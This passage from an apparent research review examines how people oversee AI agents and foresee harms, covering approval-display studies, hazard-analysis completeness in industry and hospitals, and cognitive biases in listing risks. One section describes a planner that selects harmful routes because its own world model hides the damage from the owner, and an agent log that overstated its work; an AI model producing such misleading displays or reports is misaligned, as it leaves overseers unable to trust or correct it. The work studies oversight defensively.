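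Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which would have done something the user had forbidden. Each volunteer used one of four displays, with 20 people per display. The simplest gave a short description of the next action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence directly above the buttons.

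| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

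Reviewers who read the combined consequence approved fewer than half as many harmful requests as those who read only a short description. Most of that improvement came from having more facts. The effect of stating the consequence is the difference between the last two rows. Hossain and colleagues estimate it as a reduction of 7.9 percentage points after adjusting for the mix of cases and reviewers. The 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and did not preregister their analysis.

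The stated consequence did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests whether or not they saw it. Hossain and colleagues think one sentence may compress such a chain too much, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

The volunteers had an easier task than an annotator looking for side effects, because the user's instruction was on the screen next to the consequence and they only had to notice that the two conflicted. They still approved 29 of 120 harmful requests. An owner who looks at a simulated delivery has no such instruction to compare it with unless she has already thought of the harm. However, a picture of a broken vase is probably easier to judge than a sentence about files.

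Harmful requests are also likely to be much rarer in practice than in the study. If 10 in 1,000 requests were harmful and reviewers behaved as they did with the fourth display, they would approve 2 or 3 of the harmful ones and refuse about 140 harmless ones. They probably wouldn't keep refusing that many. Hossain and colleagues expect people who seldom see a harmful request to start approving requests out of habit.

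### Outcomes that look right and are wrong

In the approval study, every consequence shown on the screen was correct. Hossain and colleagues tested separately, without participants, whether a program could find the consequences by itself. The program raised an alert in 107 of 120 harmful cases, reported that it could not tell in 6, and missed 7. Even a reviewer with excellent judgement would have seen nothing alarming in the 7 it missed.

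A simulated delivery, like the driving simulator without ambulances, can show only what its model includes, but it may still look complete to the owner. If she were asked to imagine accidents, she would know that she was guessing, but after watching the robot cross the room without touching anything, she may stop worrying about the table. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise describe a similar case, in which the model wrongly excludes a side effect as impossible, so the person relying on it does not rule out that side effect in the goal.

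Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, provide some evidence that people trust a convincing presentation too much. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first, a participant believed a log that listed three items as added to a shopping basket when the agent had added only two. In the last, a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When people using the new display missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who had used the old display, by about 0.85 standard deviations. The samples were small and the displays described work that the agent had finished, but a simulated outcome can encourage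 the same kind of trust.

The owner is more likely to be misled when the planner uses the same model to choose a plan and to show its consequences. Suppose there are 20 routes through the flat, 18 of which would damage something. The model wrongly predicts no damage on 2 of the harmful routes and is right about the rest. A planner looking for a safe route then finds four candidates, half of them harmful. If the two safe routes are long detours, the planner will choose a harmful one every time, and the owner will watch a simulation in which nothing breaks, even though the model is right about 90 percent of the routes.

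Liang and colleagues' defense of imperfect world models assumes that the model's errors are independent of what the AI does to win approval, but here the planner picks the harmful route because of the error. ReQueST does not solve the problem either. Its highly rated trajectories reveal mistakes in the networks that predict a person's marks, but the person views those trajectories through the same model of the surroundings. A separate simulator that made different mistakes would help, as would showing the owner several routes, including ones the planner rejected.

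Hossain and colleagues' own safeguards are to link each stated consequence to the recorded events behind it, and to report missing evidence as missing instead of treating it as a sign of safety. For a robot, that would mean telling the owner that the model cannot predict how far a box slides on her floor. She could then test it with an empty box, or keep the robot away from the table. The drawback is that the agent gets less done. When Hossain and colleagues hid some of the records from their program and had it block every action it could not assess, the agent completed only 76.7 percent of its harmless tasks.

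## How many hazards are found in advance, and how to estimate the rest

Saisubramanian and colleagues' doubts and Leveson and Thomas's confidence could both be justified, since a procedure can find many hazards without finding all of them. The value of labeling harms in advance depends on how large a share of them a careful team names. Researchers have tried to measure that share since the 1980s in chemical plants, hospitals and military equipment. They did not study AI agents, but their analysts faced much the same task as an annotator who labels harms before a robot has caused them.

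### Three measures of success

A test of hazard analysis needs something to stand in for the complete list of hazards that nobody has. Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, used what other analysts found, what other methods found, and accident reports. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, give the three measures as fractions:

- Reliability is the number of hazards that one analyst or team found, divided by the number that everyone in the experiment found.
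- Coverage is the number of hazards that analysts found with one method, divided by the number found in the whole experiment, counting only hazards of the kind the method looks for.
- Validity is the number of hazards in accident reports that analysts had also found with the method, divided by all the hazards in those reports.

Suppose the owner of the flat lists a soiled rug, a broken vase and a scratched wall, and her lodger lists the vase and caught hair. Together they have named four harms, so the owner's reliability is 3/4 and the lodger's is 2/4. In its first year, the robot soils the rug, catches someone's hair and shorts a socket. The owner had named only one of these three harms, the rug, so her validity is 1/3. Coverage would apply if the robot's maker had used FMEA. A rug soiled by a robot in working order would not count against the maker, because FMEA is meant to find only failures.

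Validity comes closest to measuring the share of hazards foreseen, because it relies on accident reports, which record harms that occurred. But Caseley and colleagues point out that some hazards may not have caused an accident even by the time a system is retired.

They also summarize Suokas's results for HAZOP. Reliability reached 100 percent in only one of three experiments, and fell as low as 50 percent when Suokas also counted events that could lead to an accident and permanent weaknesses that could contribute to one. Coverage was 89 percent and validity was 71 percent. The two probably differ partly because coverage leaves out hazards outside a method's scope, which also cause accidents.

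In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, and in another the analysts missed over 40 percent of the hazards in one subsystem. Suokas attributed omissions partly to analysts searching by rules of thumb more than by an exact procedure.

In *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* (1988), Suokas proposed the three measures as a standard for the chemical industry. He wrote that critics often called safety analyses incomplete, but hardly anyone had tested them. Caseley and colleagues found no published evidence that industry had used his measures by 2006.

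### Judging what a team would have found

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents from seven Finnish process plants, and 18 more from a data bank. Assessors judged which of the factors that contributed to each incident a team would have identified in a plant-wide analysis, but nobody analyzed the plants for the study. The assessors considered HAZOP, FMEA, a method for analyzing operators' mistakes, and a method for analyzing management oversight.

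Overall validity was 0.55, so by this measure the methods would have revealed a little over half of the factors. Validity was 0.66 for physical equipment, 0.49 for people's actions, and 0.33 for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and wrong diagnoses of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. The assessors expected the methods to cover management mainly in general terms. For example, an analysis might include poor maintenance but not the particular mistake that caused the incident.

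The true share may be lower than 0.55, because the assessors already knew what had gone wrong, and a cause usually looks easier to find once it is known. It could also be higher, because a real team would have known its own plant better than assessors working from written descriptions.

### Checking lists against incidents

Hospitals provide a better test, because researchers there have compared lists that teams actually made with incidents that staff reported.

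Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams in an English hospital trust that had used FMEA on two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years, 13 were of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams had not listed omitted doses, although applying the HAZOP guide word "no" to giving a dose would have identified them.

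*Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) quotes a consultant who noticed another gap in one team's list. It didn't mention that staff often fail to record when they gave a dose and when they took the blood sample, which the consultant called the most common failing of all. A doctor needs both times to interpret the drug level in the blood. Shebl asked 56 professionals to check the lists and only three replied, so there may have been more gaps.

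The incident reports are a poor record. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system captured only about 6 percent of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' files. If staff are more likely to report some kinds of failure than others, the figure of 13 in 22 could be too high or too low.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a team of seven that listed 36 possible failures in lung radiotherapy at a British hospital. The list covered 25 of the 38 incidents reported over two years. Nine of the 13 missed incidents were delays or appointment problems, which a team worried about radiation could reasonably have overlooked. Another was a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. The hospital had been treating patients this way for some time, so the team may have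 remembered some of the incidents rather than foreseen them.

*Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* cites a similar comparison, in which an institution's FMEA had not predicted 42 percent of its reported incidents.

*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) reports a stricter test, because the incidents were collected after a team at a German hospital had finished listing 23 possible failures in its radiotherapy process. Over the next 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports, of which 133 were relevant to the analysis.

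| Study | Possible failures listed | Relevant incidents | Incidents of a listed kind | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Lists by two teams | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 36 | 38 | 25 | 66% |
| Kornek and colleagues | 23 | 133 | 91 | 68% |

The 68 percent figure is high largely because 68 of the reports concerned the same failure, in which an organ that the radiation should spare was missing from the treatment plan or had the wrong label or outline. Without those reports, the list covers only 23 of 65 incidents, or 35 percent.

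The result also depends on whether one counts incidents or kinds of failure. The 91 reports fitted 11 of the 23 listed failures, and nobody reported the other 12. From the remaining 42 reports, the team derived 16 failures that it had not listed. Of the 27 kinds of failure reported, the list therefore contained 11, or 41 percent, though some of the 16 might only have contributed to an incident. The 16 new failures had risk priority numbers about as high as the original ones, so the team had not missed only minor failures.

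Even these figures may overstate how many failures the list anticipated. Staff filed a report by pressing a button for one of the listed failures or another button for a new issue, and the listed options may have led them to file some new issues as listed failures.

People who look for hazards at work do about as well. *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* cites studies in which workers missed over 40 percent of hazards in the United States, up to 57 percent in Australia and up to 33 percent in the United Kingdom. But construction sites and hospital procedures differ too much for the comparison to show how much a structured analysis helps.

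### Two teams, one system

The two antibiotic teams analyzed the same system and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Two competent teams would have produced nearly the same list if hazard analysis found nearly everything.

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) held two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent six hours on a version of FMEA designed for healthcare and identified 72 risks. The other spent two hours on a structured what-if technique, in which facilitators go through the process asking what would happen if a step went wrong, and identified 61. With partial matches counted as half, the FMEA group found 37 percent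 of the what-if group's risks, and the what-if group found 32 percent of the FMEA group's.

Both groups also missed risks that the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it. The groups worked from the same diagram, which showed only the steps under the service's own control. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, even though the clinic takes blood samples. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the method.

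Two teams of pharmacists at a teaching hospital in Sri Lanka agreed much more closely when they analyzed how the hospital dispenses medicines to outpatients (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021, *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*). One team listed 48 failures and the other 42, and 69 of these 90 entries were common to both teams. The same researcher facilitated all the meetings, which may have made the lists more alike. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Potts and colleagues also used the same facilitators for both workshops. The Sri Lankan teams may have had an easier task, since they analyzed a routine they carried out every day.

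MacGregor's *Results Matter* compares HAZOP with a method called process flow failure modes, in which an engineer follows the flow through a plant's drawings before the team meets and lists what could fail. At three oil and gas facilities, the HAZOP teams listed 822 causes of trouble and the other method produced 1,682. At one facility, the HAZOP team kept pace with the other method at first but listed only 39 percent and 20 percent as many causes in the last two sections. MacGregor suggests that its members were tired or running out of time. An owner answering a long series of questions about her flat might also do worse toward the end.

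MacGregor advocates the method that did better, and causes are different from hazards, since one hazard can have dozens of causes. He also cites 21 major incidents in the United States, where the most common contributing factor was that the hazard analysis failed to identify credible causes. As with the robot incidents, a success rate can't be calculated from these accidents.

A plant's diagrams give a complete list of its safeguards, but analysts can still omit some of them from a hazard study. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compares 16 HAZOP worksheets from similar Indonesian oil and gas facilities with the facilities' diagrams. Completeness varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and with how consistently the teams applied the method, and it tended to improve when teams repeated a study.

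### Estimating what neither team found

The overlap between two lists also gives an estimate of how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use the same reasoning to count animals. They catch, tag and release some animals, then catch a second batch. The share of tagged animals in the second batch estimates the share of the whole population that they tagged.

Caseley and colleagues give an example in which one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 30, and 15 are on both lists. The first team's 20 hazards are the tagged animals. Half of the second team's hazards are tagged, so the 20 should be about half of all the hazards, which makes 40 in total. In general, if the teams find N₁ and N₂ hazards and share N₁₂,

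N₁₂ / N₂ = N₁ / N, and therefore N = N₁ · N₂ / N₁₂

where N is the estimated total. Together the teams have found 20 + 30 − 15 = 35 different hazards, so about 5 remain. One team has found 20/40, or 50 percent, and the other has found 30/40, or 75 percent. This method, called capture-recapture, does not require anybody to wait for an accident.

Caseley and colleagues applied capture-recapture to two contractors competing for a British Ministry of Defence contract. Both were designing equipment for the same mobile platform under the same safety standard, and they had spent about the same number of hours on several hazard identification tasks. Both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Halfway through the design work, one had listed 46 hazards and the other 40, with 22 on both lists, which gave an estimated total of 46 × 40 / 22 = 83.6. Together they had listed 64 different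 hazards, so by this estimate they had both missed about 20, and each had found about half of the total.

By the end of the design work, the two contractors' lists contained 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. Together they had listed 46 hazards out of an estimated total of 46.9, and each had found more than 85 percent of that total. Caseley and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable to expect to find 85 or 86 percent of hazards early in a project.

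This improvement may be partly an artifact. At the halfway point, the contractors had listed 56 different hazards, even excluding those from optional features that the ministry later abandoned. That is more than the final estimate of 46.9 for all hazards, listed or not, so some entries must have disappeared or merged with others, perhaps because the designs had changed. A different auditor made the second comparison and may have been more willing to count two entries as the same hazard. Matching entries requires judgement. For instance, one contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals where the other wrote only "human error".

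Even experienced teams missed ordinary hazards. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation.

The two contractors also disagreed about how severe the hazards were. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. Seven ratings differed by one category, three by two, and two by three, with one contractor rating the hazard negligible and the other catastrophic. Some differences were justified, for example because one design used more toxic materials. Shebl and colleagues likewise found that the hospital teams mostly scored the severity of failures between 5 and 7 out of 10, while staff who reported similar incidents described no harm or minor harm. People who foresee the same harm may therefore give it very different penalties.

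Applied to the other pairs of teams, the formula gives results that vary widely:

| System | Hazards on each list | On both lists | On at least one list | Estimated total | Share on at least one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military equipment, halfway | 46 and 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 | 77% |
| Military equipment, end of design | 40 and 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 | 98% |
| Hospital antibiotics | 50 and 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 | 56% |
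| Warfarin clinic | 72 and 61 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 | 58% |
| Hospital pharmacy | 48 and 42 | about 35 | about 55 | 58 | 95% |

The 190 for the warfarin clinic is Potts and colleagues' own estimate. They used the statistician Douglas Chapman's version of the formula, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Without this correction, the estimate would be about 193. The correction matters most when the overlap is small, because one match more or fewer then changes the total considerably.

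### Hazards that everybody finds

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that no hazard is easier to find than another. The second assumption is almost never true. Caseley and colleagues imagine one team that finds 30 hazards and another that finds 20, all of which are among the 30. The formula gives a total of 30, which would mean the first team had found everything. But the second team may have made a cursory search and found only the obvious hazards, which the first team was bound to find too.

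MacGregor's largest comparison is similar. At an oil refinery unit, the HAZOP team listed 688 causes and the other method produced 1,470. After he deleted the causes that appeared on both lists, only 95 remained on the HAZOP list, so about 86 percent of its entries were also on the longer one. This overlap could mean that the longer list was nearly complete, or that the HAZOP team had mostly found the causes that were easy to find.

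The effect can be large. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, and two teams each have a 90 percent chance of finding any one of 40 easy hazards and a 10 percent chance of finding any one of 60 hard ones. On average, each team lists 36 easy hazards and 6 hard ones, or 42 in all. The teams share 0.9 × 0.9 × 40 = 32.4 easy hazards and 0.1 × 0.1 × 60 = 0.6 hard ones, or 33 in all. The estimated total is

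42 × 42 / 33 ≈ 53

Together they have listed 51 different hazards, so they would conclude that they had missed about 2. In fact they have missed 49.

If both teams have the same chance of finding any given hazard, the estimate comes to about N / (1 + v²), where N is the true number of hazards and v is the standard deviation of these chances across hazards, divided by their mean. The estimate is correct if all hazards are equally easy to find (v = 0) and too low otherwise. In the example, v² is about 0.87, so the estimate would be little more than half the true total.

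Hazards that neither team could have found do not affect the estimate. The 190 risks at the warfarin clinic do not include most problems communicating with other services, because both workshops used a diagram that left those services out. The contractors' final estimate of 46.9 is probably also too low, because they used similar methods and checklists and would tend to find the same hazards.

The estimate is instead too high if one team is good at finding the hazards that the other tends to miss, because their lists then overlap less than they would by chance.

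### More than two lists

With several lists, analysts can use the hazards that only one or two teams found to estimate how many hazards nobody found. The statistician Anne Chao published a formula for this purpose in 1984. For m lists it can be written

N ≈ S + ((m − 1) / m) · f₁² / (2 · f₂)

where S is the number of different hazards on all the lists together, f₁ is the number that appear on exactly one list, and f₂ is the number that appear on exactly two. If many hazards appear only once and few appear twice, there are probably many others that do not appear at all. Hazards that every team finds add to S but do not affect the estimate of what is missing, so they do less to hide the hard ones.

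With only two lists, the formula offers little protection. For the contractors at the halfway point, S is 64, f₁ is 42 and f₂ is 22, which gives 84.0, almost the same as capture-recapture. With five teams, the example of 100 hazards comes out much better. On average, the five lists would contain about 65 different hazards, of which about 20 would appear once and about 5 twice. The estimate is then

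65 + 0.8 × 20² / (2 × 5) = 97

which is close to the true 100. Chao's formula generally gives a lower bound, however. If some hazards were far harder to find than the rest, even five teams would probably underestimate the total.

Another, more practical estimate gives the probability that the next find will be new. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The probability is roughly f₁ / n, where n is the total number of finds, counting repeats. The five teams in the example made 5 × 42 = 210 finds, so the probability is 20/210, or about 10 percent. A sixth team could expect about 4 of its 42 hazards to be new.

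35 of the 100 hazards are still on no list, though that low rate might lead a team to think its work is nearly finished. The Good-Turing estimate indicates how much another search of the same kind would add, not how much is left to find. It is better suited to incident reports. If a robot's owners have reported 40 incidents, and 4 of them are each the only one of their kind, about one in ten of the next incidents will probably be of a new kind, as long as the robots and their surroundings stay much the same.

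### Two groups in the flat

Suppose two groups of people label harms for the box-pushing robot before it arrives, without talking to each other. One group lists 24 harms, the other lists 18, and 9 are on both lists. The estimated total is 24 × 18 / 9 = 48. The groups have named 33 different harms, so about 15 have no label. This gives the developers a rough idea of how many harms have a penalty of zero because nobody labeled them, but not which harms they are.

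The estimate depends heavily on how they match the lists. One group may have written "something fragile breaks" where the other wrote "the vase falls" and "the glasses break". If they match generously and count 12 shared harms, the estimated total falls to 36, with 6 on neither list. If they match strictly and count 6, the total rises to 72, with 36 on neither list. At the warfarin clinic, two researchers matched the lists separately, and their first attempts agreed only moderately, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The developers should therefore do the matching twice and report a range.

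The choice of who belongs in each group also matters, because the estimate can be too high when the groups know different things. Suppose one group is the maker's engineers and the other is members of the household. There are 40 harms, 20 that depend on how the robot works and 20 that depend on how the family lives. The engineers find 80 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second, and the household does the reverse. Each group lists 20 harms and they share about 6.4, so the estimate is 20 × 20 / 6.4 = 62.5, although only 40 harms exist and the groups have together named about 34 of them.

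If each group included both engineers and members of the household, the estimate would more likely be too low, because both groups would find the obvious harms. The developers could handle that error more easily, by treating the estimate as a minimum. But groups with the same knowledge would probably find fewer harms between them, so a better estimate might come with a shorter list of harms.

A household that cannot assemble two groups has fewer options. Caseley and colleagues suggest comparing a project with earlier ones, or tracking how many new hazards appear over time. An owner could date each harm she adds to her list. If she is still adding several a week when the robot arrives, the list is clearly incomplete, but if she has stopped, she may only have run out of ideas.

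These estimates, like the share foreseen, count every harm equally. At the warfarin clinic, the FMEA workshop gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. The what-if group had fully identified none of those 12 and partly identified 5. The 15 harms the two groups in the flat have not named could therefore include some of the worst.

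## Whether people notice what their lists leave out

An owner who labels harms alone has no second list to compare with hers, so she has to judge whether anything important is missing. A robot maker that asks her to confirm that her list is complete relies on that judgement. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people make such judgements, mostly with everyday problems such as a car that won't start.

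### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers draw to organize the things that could go wrong with a system. Theirs showed what could keep a car from starting, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief such as vandalism, and "all other problems".

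*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how researchers told college students that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility, then asked them how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The 93 students who saw the full tree put 7.8 of every 100 failures under "all other problems".

Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, so failures with those causes now belonged under "all other problems". Of every 100 failures, students with the full tree had put 7.8 under "all other problems" and 39 under the three missing branches. Students with the shorter tree should therefore have put 46.8 under "all other problems", but they put 14.0. A further 26 students saw only the three branches that had been missing from that tree. They should have put 61.1 failures under "all other problems",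 but they put 22.7.

A student who noticed no gap could raise the visible figures in proportion until they added up to 100. The branches left in the first shortened tree totaled 61.1 in the full version, so 7.8 would become 7.8 / 0.611 = 12.8. The students' actual answer was barely higher.

| Who answered | Missing branches | "Other" if they noticed nothing | Their answer | "Other" if they noticed everything |
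|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 16.7 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That may be a little harsh, because the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to fully account for the missing branches, while students with the same tree made about 4 percent of it. But the groups were small, and even the mechanics gave "all other problems" less than half the share it should have had.

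The correct answers in this experiment are other people's estimates, not records of why cars fail. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend on which branches they see, but not which estimates are closer to the truth. The mechanics and the students disagreed even about the full tree, with the mechanics blaming the battery for 41 failures in 100 and the students for 26.

A second experiment produced the same result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. In the same way, a short checklist could lead the owner of the flat to think it covered nearly everything. It could also lead her to think the robot safer than it is and leave it running while she was out.

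### Why the gaps go unnoticed

Psychologists have disagreed about the cause, and the cause matters because one of the explanations would make the students' answers reasonable. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- Availability. People judge a category by the examples that come to mind, and the words "all other problems" bring few examples to mind.
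- Ambiguity. Some causes fit more than one branch. If the starting branch is missing, a student may put a corroded cable under "battery" instead of "all other problems".
- Credibility. People assume that whoever drew the tree included every important category, so they reasonably conclude that little is left over.

Russo and Kolzow varied the story that accompanied the tree to make it more or less credible. Separately, they had people think of causes, which isolated availability, and sort causes into categories, which measured ambiguity. They found that availability was a broad problem, and that any ambiguity a tree's designers could not remove added to it. People had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but none of the underestimation came from credibility. So people probably don't make the error just out of misplaced politeness toward the experimenter, and telling an owner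 that the maker's checklist is incomplete may not help much, since the students in the original experiment had been told that their tree was incomplete.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) distinguishes two forms of availability, in which people judge either by the examples they recall or by how hard it was to recall them. In one of its experiments, people who had to produce more reasons for a failure found the task harder and gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who produced fewer, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that few other reasons existed. Later experiments found this effect in people who knew relatively little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people relied on the reasons they had recalled. Knowledge also reduced the original error but did not remove it.

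This could cause trouble for a program that prompts an owner to lengthen her list. If it asks for two more harms, she may think of them quickly and suspect that there are others, but if it asks for ten, she may struggle after the fourth and decide that her list is nearly complete. Most owners know little about robots, so they are the people most likely to make this mistake.

The program also should not treat her "yes, that's everything" as evidence that her list is complete. It could instead ask about particular categories, because a person gives a category far more weight when it is mentioned explicitly, but somebody would have to supply those categories.

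### How many possibilities people think of

The students with the fault trees were given the categories. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) reports a project for the US Office of Naval Research on how people come up with possible explanations of a situation themselves, such as what might be wrong with a car that runs badly.

In one study, the researchers chose the three most plausible explanations for each problem and treated them as the minimum for an adequate list. Only 19.9 percent of participants thought of all three, half thought of at least two, and 92 percent thought of at least one. The average was about 1.6 out of 3. The researchers picked the explanations by their own judgement, which makes the exact figures uncertain, but they report getting similar results many times with more objective criteria.

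Gettys and colleagues also found that people believed their lists were much more complete than they were. The researchers attribute both the missing explanations and the overconfidence to memory. When an explanation doesn't come to mind, people leave it off the list, and its absence doesn't make them doubt the list.

Their model of memory may help predict when a harm will come to mind. They gave people one, three or six facts about a problem and estimated from the answers that between two and three facts have to point to an explanation before a person thinks of it. People then appear to check the explanation against the remaining facts. If the same is true of harms, the owner will easily think of a stained rug, because the box is wet and the rug is pale and on the robot's route. She is less likely to think of a shorted socket, because only the wet box points to it. Guide words may help partly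 because they give her a different set of cues for the same scene.

More effort does not seem to make people's lists more complete. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* summarizes related research in which college students were asked for actions that might solve a realistic problem. They rarely thought of all the actions worth considering, and paying them substantial amounts did not improve the number or quality of their ideas. A robot maker that paid its annotators more would probably get lists with the same gaps.

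Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, suggests that researchers might gain more by studying how well people list the possible actions, circumstances and outcomes than by refining how to choose from the list. Decision theory usually starts with a finished list, but the best decision according to that list can still be a poor one in reality. The planner in the flat has the same limitation, because it accounts only for the penalties that somebody thought to enter.

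### What tends to be missing

People's omissions follow a pattern. Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, how often 41 causes of death occur in the United States. People overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated less dramatic ones that kill one person at a time. They judged homicide to be more common than death from stomach cancer, though stomach cancer killed about five times as many people.

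People's estimates of how often each cause of death occurs resembled newspaper coverage. In two newspapers on opposite coasts, articles about accidental deaths outnumbered articles about deaths from disease by more than three to one, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. Even among causes that were equally common, people gave higher estimates for those the papers reported more, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85. Slovic and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, since newspapers may also report what readers already care about.

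An owner who learns about robots from the news will therefore probably list a broken vase and a frightened cat. She may leave out the track that a robot's wheels wear into the parquet over two years, or the noise that wakes the neighbor's baby. Records of past incidents could have the same bias, because people report a smeared carpet more readily than a slightly duller floor.

Experts also tend to leave out certain things. Slovic and colleagues give examples of several kinds:

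- One event can defeat safeguards that were supposed to be independent. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems.
- A failure in one part can destroy another that seems unrelated. The designers of the DC-10 aircraft did not realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would wreck vital controls.
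- Effects can build up slowly. People had long recognized accidents to coal miners as a cost of coal power, but they were slow to discover the effects of acid rain.
- People can respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged building on the flood plain, so the average yearly damage became greater than before.

The last kind applies directly to advance labels. After spending an evening labeling harms, the owner may feel she has dealt with the problem and stop watching the robot.

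Experts and lay people also tend to be too sure of their answers. When people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had correctly named the more common of two causes of death, they were right only 73 percent of the time. In another experiment, researchers gave people a 20-minute lecture on odds and urged them to match their confidence to their knowledge. People then used extreme odds less often, but when they gave odds of at least 50 to 1, they were still right only 83 percent of the time, instead of about 98 percent. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

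### Imagining that the harm has already happened

A popular remedy is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who promoted the technique, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He attributed the figure to an experiment in *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989).

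Mitchell, Russo and Pennington had people explain past and future events, some certain and others only possible. People gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when the event was certain. Whether it was in the past or the future made little difference. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not check them against what later happened, so the experiment does not show how many were correct.

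Suppose the technique lengthens the owner's list from 10 harms to 13. If about half of the extra harms proved real, as with the failures on the German hospital's list, she would have foreseen one or two more. The share would probably be lower, since people tend to name the most obvious harms first. The other extra harms would be false alarms.

The technique may also help with only part of the owner's task. If the program tells her that the vase is broken and asks how it happened, she may think of the sliding box, the unsteady table or the tablecloth, which helps her predict how a harm she has already named could happen. If it tells her only that the robot has done something terrible, she still has to think of what the robot did, and pretending it is December may not bring to mind the things she doesn't think of in June.

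### Adding detail and adding people

Another remedy is to split broad categories into narrower ones. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects on people's estimates, but presenting one branch as two separate branches increased its perceived importance. A maker could draw attention to a neglected category this way, for example by splitting "harm to people" into "a person asleep on the floor" and "a person who trips". But this would not help the owner notice a category missing from the list. And if the maker splits only "damage to furniture", the owner may worry more about furniture and less about the sleeper.

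A maker could also bring in more people. In the English hospital study, a second team made the first team's list two-thirds longer, but both teams overlooked omitted doses.

A group of people with different backgrounds should notice more omissions, because different things come to mind for each of them. *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction* (Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich, 2025) reviews 40 methods for foreseeing the harmful consequences of new technology. All of them guard against one-sided views, at least by including participants with diverse backgrounds, and 29 also ask people to deliberately consider opposing perspectives. This shows what the designers of these methods believe works, but estimating how much diversity helps would require comparing how well mixed and uniform groups of the same size foresee harms that later occur.

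### The last seconds before an accident

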